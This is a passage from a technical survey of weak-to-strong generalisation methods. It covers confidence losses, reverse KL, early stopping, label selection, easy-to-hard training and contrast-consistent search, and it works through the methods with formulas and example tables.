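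Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than with plain fine-tuning. The loss also helped little, or hurt performance, when supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. This fits the worked examples, since a student that is barely better than its supervisor will often be the one that is wrong when they disagree. The largest students also trained with a higher α, so size may not explain all of the difference between students.

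The auxiliary loss significantly reduced students' agreement with their supervisors, mainly because students repeated fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, a student agreed with its supervisor less often than it was correct. On a yes-or-no task, this is possible only if the student repeats less than half of the supervisor's mistakes, so these students rejected most of them despite training on labels with errors of the same kind. The loss also made students less likely to pick up errors late in training, so there was less to gain from early stopping.

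On seven of the language tasks, the researchers also tried prompting the student with a few weakly labelled examples instead of fine-tuning it. For the largest students, this worked about as well as plain fine-tuning or better, but generally not as well as fine-tuning with the confidence loss. The knowledge that the loss drew out was apparently not hard to reach in these models.

The formula may also explain why the loss achieved so little (an average PGR of 0.046 ± 0.108) when the weak label was written into the prompt. If the student starts out copying a weak label of 0.2, its prediction rounds to 0 and its target becomes 0.05. The added term then makes the student more confident in the copied answer. The loss can protect the student's own knowledge only if the student is answering from that knowledge, rather than copying, when α becomes large.

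### Entropy minimisation and self-training

The confidence loss adapts two older methods from semi-supervised learning, in which only some of the training examples have labels. One is self-training, in which a model labels examples with its own predictions and then trains on those labels as if they were correct. The added term does this at every step, so the labels change as the student does.

Entropy minimisation trains a model to be sure of its answers on unlabelled examples. The entropy of a yes-or-no prediction is

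H(f) = −[f log f + (1 − f) log(1 − f)]

The entropy of a binary prediction is highest at a probability of 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. Penalizing entropy makes sense if the classes overlap very little, because a good classifier should then rarely be undecided, and a boundary that leaves many examples near 0.5 is probably in the wrong place. In semi-supervised learning, correct labels on some examples help keep the model from becoming confident in the wrong boundary. With weak supervision, the only labels available for this are imperfect.

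Burns and colleagues also tried adding an entropy term directly, and a squared term that rewards predictions far from 0.5. (The entropy formula printed in their paper would reward uncertainty, so its sign is presumably a misprint.) Both terms helped in early experiments with linear probes, but generally did worse than the version with rounding in experiments that fine-tuned whole models.

The versions differ most when the student is undecided. At a prediction of 0.51, the rounded answer pushes the log-odds up by 0.49, but the entropy term pushes by only 0.01. At 0.9, the entropy term pushes harder, by 0.20 compared with 0.10. So the entropy term mostly strengthens answers that are already fairly confident. With a weak label of 0.2 and an α of 0.75, it would let a prediction of 0.55 fall back towards the label, whereas the rounded version would push it up.

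The researchers also tested a target proportional to the product of the student's and the supervisor's probabilities:

m = f·f_w / [f·f_w + (1 − f)·(1 − f_w)]

This is the same as adding the two models' log-odds. A label of 0.5 leaves the student's prediction unchanged, and any other label moves it towards the answer the label favours, though very little if the student is confident. The product target consistently beat plain fine-tuning in preliminary tests on two language tasks, but did much worse than the main confidence loss. The product target doesn't depend on the other examples in a batch, which, according to the paper, might make it easier to adapt to tasks where the model generates text.

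EleutherAI tested two more versions in 2024. One used the student's unrounded prediction in the mixed target, which amounts to an entropy penalty if gradients also flow through the target. If the target were held fixed, the student's part of it would equal the prediction and contribute no gradient. The other version, a confidence window, kept ordinary cross-entropy but skipped every example on which the student was already confident. Neither was convincingly better than ordinary cross-entropy on all examples.

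### Adjusting the weight for each image

A fixed α gives the student's answer the same weight on every example. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, proposed calculating a separate weight β for each image. Write f̂ for the student's top answer and f̂_w for the supervisor's. Their formula is

β = exp(CE(f, f̂)) / [exp(CE(f, f̂)) + exp(CE(f, f̂_w))]

The student is meant to rely on its own prediction when it is confident and on the supervisor otherwise, but the formula as printed does not do this. If p is the student's probability for its own top answer and q its probability for the supervisor's, the formula simplifies to β = q/(p + q). When the two models agree, β is 0.5. When they disagree, q is smaller than p, so β is below 0.5 and shrinks as the student becomes more confident. For example, if the student gives an answer a probability of 0.7 and the supervisor's label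 gives it 0.2, β is 0.3 and the target is 0.44, so the student moves back towards the label. If the student's probability is 0.99, β is only 0.01 and the loss is almost the same as plain cross-entropy.

The paper's analysis of β is consistent with this reading, since more images are at exactly 0.5 as the student agrees more with its supervisor. The adaptive version may therefore work for a different reason than the one given, perhaps because it is more conservative than a high fixed α.

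The confidence loss produced only small gains. In one experiment, a ResNet-50 with 80.36% accuracy on ImageNet supervised a larger model that had learned from unlabelled images. This student reached 82.32% with ordinary training on the supervisor's soft labels, 82.38% with the fixed confidence loss and 82.51% with the adaptive one. It reached 83.53% when trained on correct labels. Guo and colleagues also found that results were more sensitive to α than to the temperature that their own method uses instead.

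### Reversing the loss

Another approach is to change the main term of the loss from the usual KL(supervisor‖student) to reverse KL, KL(student‖supervisor), as Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) do in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*. They argue that the usual loss makes the student match the supervisor's whole distribution, including small probabilities that may be mostly noise, while reverse KL concentrates on the answers the supervisor is confident about.

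On a yes-or-no question this argument has less force, because the probability of one answer determines the probability of the other. Both losses are also zero at the same point, where the student's prediction equals the label, but their training steps differ in size. The reverse KL update contains a factor of f·(1 − f), which is close to zero for confident predictions, so training with it does little to correct a student that confidently disagrees with the label.

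The table shows each loss's push on the student's log-odds in the two earlier examples and for a student that disagrees much more confidently. α is 0.75 in the losses that use it. Reverse cross-entropy is reverse KL without the student's entropy term.

| Loss | Label 0.2, student 0.7 | Label 0.9, student 0.3 | Label 0.2, student 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | −0.50 | +0.60 | −0.79 |
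| Confidence loss with rounding | +0.10 | −0.08 | −0.19 |
| Entropy term | +0.01 | +0.02 | −0.16 |
| Squared term | −0.06 | +0.09 | −0.19 |
| Product target | −0.33 | +0.49 | −0.03 |
| Adaptive weight, as printed | −0.26 | +0.33 | −0.78 |
| Reverse KL | −0.47 | +0.64 | −0.06 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | −0.29 | +0.46 | −0.01 |

Only the version with rounding clearly pushes an unsure student away from its label. The product target and the two reverse losses let the label correct an unsure student and mostly leave a confident one alone. These losses look safer, since the student in the middle column would learn from a correct label. But they help a student less when it is right but unsure, and they protect a confident student's mistakes as much as its knowledge.

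Yao and colleagues tested the reverse losses on predicting which of two responses is more helpful or more harmless, with 4,000 weakly labelled comparisons for each. Among GPT-2 models, reverse KL beat ordinary KL in all 12 combinations of supervisor, student and dataset, and reverse cross-entropy did at least as well as ordinary cross-entropy in 10. Among Pythia models, the reverse losses were ahead in only 7 of 12. Yao and colleagues suggest that the Pythia supervisors were better and so produced less noise to filter out. They warn that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise or a supervisor's biases. They tested no student larger than about 1.5 billion parameters.

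*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) combines ordinary and reverse cross-entropy in proportions that depend on how far the weak label is from 0.5.

### Later tests of the original loss

None of these later experiments reproduced a gain as large as the one reported in 2023. EleutherAI's replication followed the original design most closely and used an α of 0.5. The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on a paired t-test and 0.079 on a rank test).

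This does not contradict the original result. EleutherAI estimates that its two models fall in a part of the 2023 plots where the loss also made little difference. The median threshold might also place the boundary between yes and no better, but EleutherAI's AUC scores would not reflect that gain.

Yao and colleagues also added the confidence term to their GPT-2 experiments on harmlessness and found a slight improvement. They kept α at 0.2 because they worried the term would be unstable in small batches. At that weight, a label below 0.375 can still turn a student's yes into a no, so their test provides little evidence about the stronger setting. With the confidence term, reverse cross-entropy consistently did better than ordinary cross-entropy.

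The clearest failure comes from image classification with many classes. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (Li, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, as the student. The student sorted images in six styles into 345 categories. The table gives accuracy in percent for linear probes on CLIP, ordered from the most accurate supervisor to the least.

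| Image style | Supervisor | Cross-entropy | Confidence loss | Soft-label distillation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 85.1 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 83.7 | 85.3 |
| Paintings | 67.9 | 64.9 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 72.2 |
| Clip art | 67.2 | 67.0 | 67.4 | 70.7 | 74.3 |
| Sketches | 52.3 | 55.3 | 56.8 | 59.9 | 66.6 |
| Quick drawings | 46.7 | 45.6 | 30.6 | 48.2 | 49.9 |
| Infographics | 31.7 | 30.6 | 18.4 | 35.8 | 50.8 |
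| Average | 58.5 | 57.7 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 66.5 |

The confidence loss beat cross-entropy on four styles by up to two points, but lost 15 points on quick drawings and 12 on infographics, the two styles with the least accurate supervisors. CLIP also does poorly on quick drawings before any training. A likely explanation is that the student's early answers were mostly wrong and the loss reinforced them, but Li and colleagues did not test this. The median threshold also has no simple equivalent with 345 classes.

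The confidence loss does help CLIP in some other settings. When Li and colleagues trained the text prompt that describes each category, rather than a linear probe, the loss raised the average from 55.4% to 57.5%, although results on infographics still got worse. On OfficeHome, another collection of images in several styles, it improved the average by more than two points whether they trained prompts or linear probes. On the 345-class data, however, training linear probes to match the supervisor's soft labels beat the confidence loss on five of the six styles, so comparing the loss only with plain cross-entropy can overstate its benefit.

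The loss is also harder to apply to generated text, which has no single yes-or-no prediction to round. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) tried a substitute on GPT-4o-mini, whose weights were not available for training with a custom loss. Each training question appeared twice, once with the weak teacher's answer and once with the strong student's own. This improved accuracy over training on the teacher's answers alone. But the training was meant to pass on the teacher's style, and the student picked up less of it because half of its examples were in its own style.

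## Early stopping, regularisation and selecting labels

The auxiliary confidence loss changes the student's training target. Researchers have also tried more conventional ways to keep a student from learning its supervisor's errors, such as ending training sooner, limiting how much training can change the model, and discarding labels that are probably wrong. The first two are general-purpose techniques and have achieved little. Selecting labels has worked better, but the method with the strongest results needs a supply of correct labels.

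### Learning errors without memorising examples

Overfitting usually means that a model has memorised its training examples after many passes over them, so it does well on those and badly on new ones. A student can also overfit to its supervisor by learning a rule that predicts the supervisor's mistakes, even on new examples. If code reviewers regularly approve long programs with hidden flaws, a student can learn to do the same from the first few thousand labels, even if no program appears twice.

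*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports this effect in reward modelling, where the students trained for only one epoch. When student and supervisor were close in size, accuracy typically rose throughout training. When the gap was larger, accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before the epoch ended.

The usual defence against overfitting is to hold back some labelled examples and stop training when the model's score on them peaks. Here the held-back labels come from the same supervisor and contain the same kinds of mistakes. In the invented example below, the supervisor's accuracy is 0.70 and the strong ceiling is 0.90. As before, A is the student's agreement with the supervisor where the supervisor is right, and B is its agreement where the supervisor is wrong.

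| | Partway through the first pass | End of the first pass | After several passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Agreement with held-back weak labels | 0.751 | 0.882 | 0.855 |
| Accuracy | 0.781 | 0.762 | 0.747 |
| PGR | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Stopping training when agreement with the weak labels on new examples is highest gives the middle column. This avoids the damage from memorising individual labels, because memorising lowers that agreement, but it doesn't prevent the model from learning the supervisor's habits, which raises agreement and also does damage.

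### What better timing would be worth

Burns and colleagues estimated the value of perfectly timed early stopping by choosing the point in training where each student scored best against correct test labels. In reward modelling, this added about 5 points of PGR. On language tasks, it added 15 points compared with training to the end, and 10 compared with using held-back weak labels to decide when to stop. Stopping with weak labels therefore seems to capture about a third of the possible benefit on language tasks, though this estimate is rough because it comes from subtracting medians. Choosing the best of many noisy scores also slightly exaggerates the gain from perfect timing.

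The researchers call stopping on correct labels "cheating", because a real weak supervisor could not provide those labels. They treat the result as a sign of how much students lose by imitating errors. At the widest gaps on language tasks, stopping on correct labels rather than weak ones added about 15 points with plain fine-tuning, but only about 5 with the confidence loss, which had already prevented much of the overfitting.

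Their appendix says that they used weak labels to decide when to stop training the language students, so the PGRs for plain fine-tuning on those tasks may already include this benefit. However, the paper says elsewhere that the students were trained without early stopping. EleutherAI also used weak labels for early stopping in 2024. Because results varied between tasks, it concluded that developers would need a validation set with labels more reliable than ordinary human supervision, if only to check that a model had generalised as they intended.

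### Regularisers without a clear benefit

Regularisation discourages a model from adopting some of the solutions that fit its training data. In EleutherAI's Bayesian description, the weak labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's rule than for the truth, but pretraining may give the student a prior that favours the truth. A regulariser makes the student rely more on that prior.

Burns and colleagues tried a range of standard techniques in preliminary experiments.

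| Technique | What it does | Problem it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Shrinks the parameters slightly at each step | Fitting the weak labels with large, specialised weights |
| Dropout | Switches off random parts of the network during training | Reliance on a few features that predict the labels |
| Low-rank updates (LoRA) | Restricts the change in each layer to a few directions | Moving too far from the pretrained model |
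| Probe, then fine-tune | Trains a linear layer on the frozen model before training all of it | Damage to the pretrained representation early in training |
| Weight averaging | Keeps a running average of the parameters | Dependence on the last training steps, and poor results on shifted data |
| Noise-robust loss | Weakens the pull of labels that the student finds unlikely | Fitting wrong labels |
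| Consistency under rephrasing | Rewards giving the same answer to an input and to the student's own rephrasing of it | Answers that depend on wording |

The noise-robust loss, called generalised cross-entropy, is

(1 − p^q)/q

where p is the student's probability for the label and q is between 0 and 1. It multiplies the usual training push by p^q. With q at 0.7, a label that the student considers 10% likely has about a fifth of its normal influence, while one at 90% keeps about 93%.

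None of these techniques clearly improved on plain fine-tuning. Adding random noise to the weak labels made them harder to imitate, especially early in training, but the students ended up no better. The researchers didn't tune every method fully, so some might still work with more tuning.

One possible reason is that the students, especially the larger ones, were already poor at imitating their supervisors. The paper suggests that regularisation may matter more for students that can easily fit their supervisors' errors. These techniques also don't distinguish the supervisor's errors from the intended concept, so they should help only if learning the errors takes a larger or more specialised change to the model than learning the task. When the researchers wrote the weak label into the prompt, for example, copying it presumably took only a small change, so limiting the size of the change would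 not have prevented it.

The result for rephrasing need not conflict with Lang and colleagues' theory, in which giving similar inputs the same answer corrects errors only if mislabelled inputs have correctly labelled neighbours. A rephrased question brings no new label, so if the original label is wrong, consistency can spread the mistake to the new wording.

### Relabelling with the student's own knowledge

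EleutherAI tried to make Llama 3 8B rely more on what it had learned in pretraining. The standard training already included low-rank updates and the confidence loss, so these experiments tested whether anything further would help.

In strong-to-strong training, the trained student relabels its own training set, and a fresh copy of the pretrained model then learns from the new labels. If the student is more accurate than its supervisor, the new labels are better than the supervisor's, and even a copy that reproduced the new labels perfectly would do no worse than the first student. EleutherAI ran two rounds and found no consistent improvement. A fresh copy can still learn the errors the first student learned, and after many rounds the labels might drift towards the rule most salient to the model, even if it isn't the intended one.

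EleutherAI also tested a regularised linear probe and a nearest-neighbour probe on activations from halfway through the pretrained model. The nearest-neighbour probe answered according to the weak labels of the 50 training inputs with the most similar activations. EleutherAI used the probes to answer the test questions directly, to drop the 10% of training examples on which probe and weak label disagreed most, and to replace the weak labels. All three uses did poorly compared with ordinary training, although the probes sometimes beat the student on individual datasets. As in Lang and colleagues' theory, a nearest-neighbour probe can correct a wrong label only if most of the similar inputs are labelled correctly.

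### Keeping only confident labels

The simplest way to select labels is to keep those in which the supervisor is most confident. Burns and colleagues kept only the most confident 5 to 20% of examples in each class. On both language tasks and chess, this helped when the labels were very poor, around 60% accurate, but stopped helping at around 70 to 80%.

The supervisors' confidence was typically well calibrated (labels with 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time), so it was not the problem. But the filter discards at least 80% of the data, and as the supervisor improves, it removes fewer errors for the same loss of data. On the language tasks, soft labels also made the filter less necessary, because a label of 0.55 trains the student to favour yes only slightly over no.

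Even with good calibration, some confident labels are wrong. If those errors follow a pattern, the filter can leave the student with a smaller dataset in which nothing contradicts them.

### Combining several supervisors

Disagreement between supervisors can reveal errors that one supervisor makes confidently. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned five models of about one billion parameters on 5,000 correctly labelled SciQ questions. These models, which were 68.5% to 73.1% accurate, then labelled another 5,000 questions for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student.

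The simplest way to combine them is to average their losses, which in effect averages their labels. In the Bayesian version, the student outputs two amounts of evidence, a for yes and b for no, and its probability of yes is a/(a + b). Outputs of (9, 1) and (90, 10) both give a probability of 0.9, but the second indicates more certainty in that probability.

For a label of yes, the main part of the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, −log[a/(a + b)]. The loss also penalises evidence for the answer that a label rejects. If all five supervisors confidently say yes, this penalty falls almost entirely on b. If they are split, it falls on both a and b, so the student learns to have little evidence for either answer. The method therefore keeps every example but discourages certainty where the supervisors disagree.

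The table gives PGR on SciQ. For the groups of five, it is the average of the PGRs calculated against each supervisor.

| | Without the confidence loss | With the confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best result with one supervisor | 0.603 | 0.714 |
| Five supervisors, averaged | 0.641 | 0.754 |
| Five supervisors, Bayesian | 0.627 | 0.828 |

By itself, the Bayesian method was no better than averaging. It helped only when combined with the confidence loss, where it raised accuracy from 85.3% to 86.6%, or 13 more correct answers on a test of 1,000 questions. The pattern was the same on a second dataset, CosmosQA, with three supervisors, where the Bayesian method's PGR was 0.247 without the confidence loss and 0.571 with it. FlyingSquid, an older method that estimates each labeller's accuracy from patterns of agreement, had PGRs of 0.272 and 0.303 respectively.

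On SciQ, the method needs no correct labels beyond those used to train the supervisors. On a harder task, extracting details such as times and names from spoken requests, Cui and colleagues also weighted the supervisors by performance. This raised average PGR from 0.589 to 0.668, but results varied enough between runs that the difference could be due to chance. BLOOM, the supervisor with the lowest score, received one of the two largest weights. The weights seem to depend on how well each supervisor's student performed, and measuring that requires correct labels.

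Cui and colleagues report that pairs of supervisors agreed on about 75% of the SciQ test questions, and they take this as evidence that the models make different mistakes. But two models that are each 71% accurate and make unrelated mistakes would agree on only about 59% of yes-or-no questions. If they agree on 75%, both are wrong on about 16.5% of questions, which is more than half of each model's errors. If we kept only the questions on which such a pair agreed, about 22% of the labels would still be wrong, compared with 29% across all the questions. Neither averaging nor the Bayesian penalty can detect an error that all the supervisors share.

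### Agreement among neighbours

In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) add a second signal, whether the labellers also agree about similar examples. They trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a written argument, on arguments answering questions such as whether reducing the activity of one gene in a human cell changes the activity of another.

Six automated labellers judged each step, and a majority vote decided its label. Three were the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with different prompts. The other three were smaller Qwen3 models, each of which continued the argument from that step several times. Each smaller model's vote was "correct" if enough continuations reached the right final answer.

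The agreement score for a step is 1 minus the variance of the six votes, so a unanimous vote scores 1 and an even split scores 0.75. The neighbourhood score is the average agreement score of the 20 most similar steps. It can be high even when similar steps have different labels. For example, it is 1 if the labellers unanimously accept half of the 20 steps and unanimously reject the rest.

Splitting both scores into high and low gives four groups of steps. Chan and colleagues selected arguments so that the four groups made up similar shares of the training data. In other experiments, they trained only on the labels from certain groups.

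In the test, the reward model chose the best of eight arguments about a cell type it had not seen in training. Training on 100,000 selected arguments gave an F1 score (a combined measure of false positives and missed positives) of about 64.5, compared with 64.0 for all 351,000. Training only on steps with high scores for both signals used about 62% of the labels and gave an F1 of about 64. Selection therefore reduced the amount of data used with little change in quality. When a different model wrote the arguments, the full dataset did better, at 70.6 against 68.4 and 69.7 for two selected sets.

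The selected sets also gave slightly higher accuracy on a separate task about genetic variants and disease, at 84.5% and 84.1% against 83.4% for the full set. All the accuracies reported for this task are consistent with a test of 290 questions, so the gain is probably two or three questions.

These labels are noisy, but not weak in the usual sense, since the largest labeller has eight times as many parameters as the student. No expert marked the individual steps, but every labeller either had the correct final answer in its prompt or had its continuations scored against it. All six could therefore label a flawed step as correct if it tends to lead to the right answer, even though catching such steps is the main reason for training a process reward model. Chan and colleagues extend Lang and colleagues' theory to this method, but they assume that each label's reliability score equals its probability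 of being correct, which doesn't hold when labellers share errors.

### Learning which labels to trust

Confidence and agreement are indirect signs that a label is right. *Trust Functions* instead trains a small neural network to predict correctness from the weak teacher's internal activations. The method has four steps.

1. The teacher answers questions from a source dataset with known answers, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
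2. The small network learns to predict these marks from the teacher's last-layer activations at the end of its answer.
3. The teacher answers questions from the target dataset, and the network gives each answer a trust score.
4. The student trains on the answers with the highest scores.

For general-knowledge questions, the source was MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and the targets were five other question sets. For mathematics, the researchers trained the network on MATH, used the network to select from the teacher's answers to harder problems, and tested the student on AIME competition problems. For chess, the source and target were separate parts of the same puzzle collection. The table shows some of the results as percentages. The last four columns all use the same number of training examples.

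| Test and student | Teacher | Student before training | Random weak labels | Confident labels | Trusted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| AIME, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
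| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

The paper uses the student's score before training as the zero point for recovery, which is stricter than PGR here. For OLMo2-13B on general knowledge, recovery was 12% with random labels and 96% with trusted ones. The student would already have a PGR of 0.81 before training, and the PGRs corresponding to those two results would be 0.83 and 0.99.

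Across eight students, trusted labels beat random ones by 1.0 to 6.2 points on general knowledge. Compared with a better confidence filter, which gave the teacher five worked examples before measuring its confidence, they ranged from 0.2 points worse to 3.0 points better. Keeping only answers that two teachers agreed on was less effective, and for the three largest Qwen students it did worse than choosing at random.

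The two students compared in the last row trained on different chess puzzles, so the result does not show that weak labels were better than correct ones in general. Qwen3-14B scored 43.6% when trained on the trusted puzzles with the correct moves, almost the same as with the teacher's moves. Most of the advantage that the student trained on the teacher's moves had over the 39.9% in the table therefore came from the choice of puzzles. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but randomly chosen puzzles of matching difficulty gave only 35.9%, so difficulty alone does not explain the gain for this student.

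The researchers also repeated the procedure on chess, using each trained student as the next teacher. This raised Qwen3-14B's score to 48.2%, but each new teacher needed its own trust function, which required more puzzles with known answers.

Unlike a confidence filter, a trust function can reject confident errors if the teacher's activations differ when it makes them. About 98% of the answers it kept were correct on general knowledge and 95% on chess, but only 69% on the harder mathematics problems. It also worked less well when the source and target tasks had different formats. Training it requires identifiable mistakes in the source data, so it may accept a new kind of mistake that appears only in the target data.

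A small set of correct labels from the target task can help set the threshold for trust. If n of these examples pass a given threshold and a share r of them are wrong, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true error rate is no more than

r + √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

If 500 examples pass, 4% of them are wrong and δ is 0.05, this limit is about 9.5%. The researchers chose the most inclusive threshold whose limit was at most 10%, which kept 16.1% of the data. The guarantee applies to a threshold fixed in advance, and trying many thresholds without a correction weakens it.

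The method also needs the teacher's activations, which are not available when the teacher is a human reviewer. Using it with human reviewers would require some other evidence of when they are likely to be wrong.

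## Supervising with easy examples only, or with no labels

Selecting weak labels carefully still leaves some wrong ones in the training set. Developers could instead collect labels only for cases that people can judge reliably, and rely on the model to generalize to harder ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. They have also tried unsupervised elicitation, which uses no labels and searches for answers that are consistent with one another, according to the model.

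In the code review example, the reviewers would label only the short scripts. Predicting the reviewers' labels would then no longer fit the data better than the intended concept does. The two would fit equally well, like the two reporters in the SmartVault.

### Training on easy chess puzzles

OpenAI's 2023 paper "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" uses chess puzzles to test training on easy examples only. Each puzzle, taken from Lichess, has an Elo rating that reflects how strong a player must be to solve it. The researchers fine-tuned models on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300, with the correct moves as labels. They then tested the models on all puzzles and separately on those rated 2000 or above.

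These models did better than the same models without fine-tuning over the whole test set, but about the same or slightly worse on the hard puzzles. The gains extended beyond the training range, often to puzzles rated 1500 or more, but not to the hardest ones. The ratings are an imperfect measure of difficulty for a model, since they reflect human performance on the whole puzzle and the models had to find only the first move.

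For language tasks, which have no such ratings, the researchers based difficulty on how large a model had to be to get an example right consistently. They trained models on equal numbers of correctly labelled examples below various difficulty cutoffs. Accuracy generally rose as they included harder examples, but large models trained on easy examples still often did well.

In a preliminary test, GPT-4 judged which of two questions was easier, and students trained on only the easiest 30% or 50%. Their accuracy rose more steeply with model size than the accuracy of students trained on weak labels. But GPT-4's judgments were noisy, and some hard questions probably ended up in the easy set, which would make the result look better than it should.

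### Hard for people or hard for models

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They measured difficulty in seven ways, six based on people (such as school grade level) and one on a model's loss. Models trained on easy data often did relatively well on hard data, sometimes as well as models trained on hard data. Because hard examples also cost more to label and contain more mistakes, Hase and colleagues argue that it can be better to collect easy ones, even for someone who cares only about hard questions.

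A larger study found less transfer. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, rated the examples in six datasets from the answers of thousands of language models. They used Item Response Theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In the simplest version of the theory,

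probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

Neither easy nor hard training data gave consistent improvements over the full range of difficulty.

The different measures of difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. A question can be hard for people but easy for a language model, for instance because it depends on an obscure fact. Easy examples then only have to elicit knowledge the model already has. A question that most language models get wrong is more likely to need a capability the model lacks, which no choice of easy examples will elicit. If this is right, human difficulty is the more relevant measure when people supervise a model that has more knowledge than they do, but good results on questions that are hard for people are only weak evidence about questions near the limit of the model's ability.

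The training method matters too. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes models trained on problems with graphs of at most 14 nodes and edges in total, then tested on larger ones. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved accuracy on the larger problems. The best was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards attempts that score above the model's average on the same problem. Accuracy still fell as the problems grew.

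### Few good labels or many poor ones

Labelling only easy cases and spending longer on each label both give up quantity for quality. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) studies this trade-off.

The choice between a few careful labels and many quick ones depends on whether the quick labels' errors are random or systematic. Suppose one careful, correct label costs as much as nine quick ones, each of which is right 70% of the time. If the errors are random, a majority vote of nine is right about 90% of the time. Spreading the nine labels over similar questions would have much the same effect and would show the student more varied inputs. But if the quick labellers get a certain kind of question wrong 70% of the time, a majority vote of nine is wrong about 90% of the time on those questions, and buying more of their labels only makes the student more confident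 in the wrong answers.

Quantity presumably also matters more when the labels have to teach a capability than when they only have to elicit one.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, a 2022 paper by Burns and colleagues that predates the weak-to-strong experiments, uses no labels at all. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. A model's internal representation of truth should satisfy this rule, and Burns and colleagues expected that few other features would.

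Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has three steps and leaves the language model itself unchanged.

1. Write each question twice, once with the answer yes and once with the answer no. "Is 9 a prime number? Yes" and "Is 9 a prime number? No" form a contrast pair.
2. Run the model on both versions and record its activations. Subtract the average of all the yes activations from each yes activation, and do the same for no.
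3. Train a linear probe to turn each activation into a probability that the statement is true. Call these p⁺ for the yes version and p⁻ for the no version.

*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) writes the loss for one pair in an equivalent form:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. By itself, it would allow the probe to output 0.5 for everything, so the other term pushes the smaller probability towards zero.

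| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The probability that the answer is yes is then the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Without the subtraction in step 2, a probe could get a loss of zero by giving 1 to every statement that ends in "Yes" and 0 to every statement that ends in "No".

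The CCS loss doesn't distinguish true from false. A probe that outputs (0.1, 0.9) wherever another outputs (0.9, 0.1) has the same loss and gives the opposite answers. CCS therefore sorts the answers into two groups without showing which group is true. Researchers usually report whichever assignment scores better against correct labels, so the published accuracies rely on a small amount of supervision.

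Across ten language datasets, the method beat asking the model directly, but this result did not show that the probe was detecting the model's latent knowledge.

### Other features that satisfy the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features satisfy the CCS loss just as well as knowledge does. For any binary property of a question, a probe can output 1 for the yes version and 0 for the no version if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two outputs always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero.

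Suppose the questions ask whether a number is prime, and each prompt mentions a professor's opinion. The table gives (p⁺, p⁻) for three probes.

| Number | Prime? | Professor says prime? | Probe for truth | Probe for the professor | Probe for numbers above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Yes | Yes | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 9 | No | Yes | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 11 | Yes | No | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
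| 15 | No | No | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

All three probes have a loss of zero on every question, but the professor's probe and the one for numbers above 10 are each right only half the time. More questions would not help, because probes like these can be constructed for any number of questions.

A linear probe can follow such a property only if the model's activations represent it in a form the probe can read, so in practice the result depends on which properties the model represents most strongly. When Farquhar and colleagues gave the model prompts that described a character's opinion or contained irrelevant words, CCS could classify statements by that opinion or those words instead of by correctness. They conclude that unsupervised methods find whatever feature is most prominent, and they expect future methods to have trouble distinguishing a model's own knowledge from that of a character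 it simulates.

This is the human simulator problem again. A reviewer who would call a program safe would also reject the statement that it is unsafe, so the reviewer's opinions pass the consistency test whether or not they are true.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a partial remedy. The subtraction in step 2 removes the most prominent difference within a pair, the yes or no at the end, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. Cluster-norm sorts the pairs into groups with similar activations and subtracts the averages within each group. In the example above, one group might contain the questions where the professor says prime. Every yes version in that group agrees with the professor, so subtracting the group's averages removes that agreement.

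### Labels that predict one another

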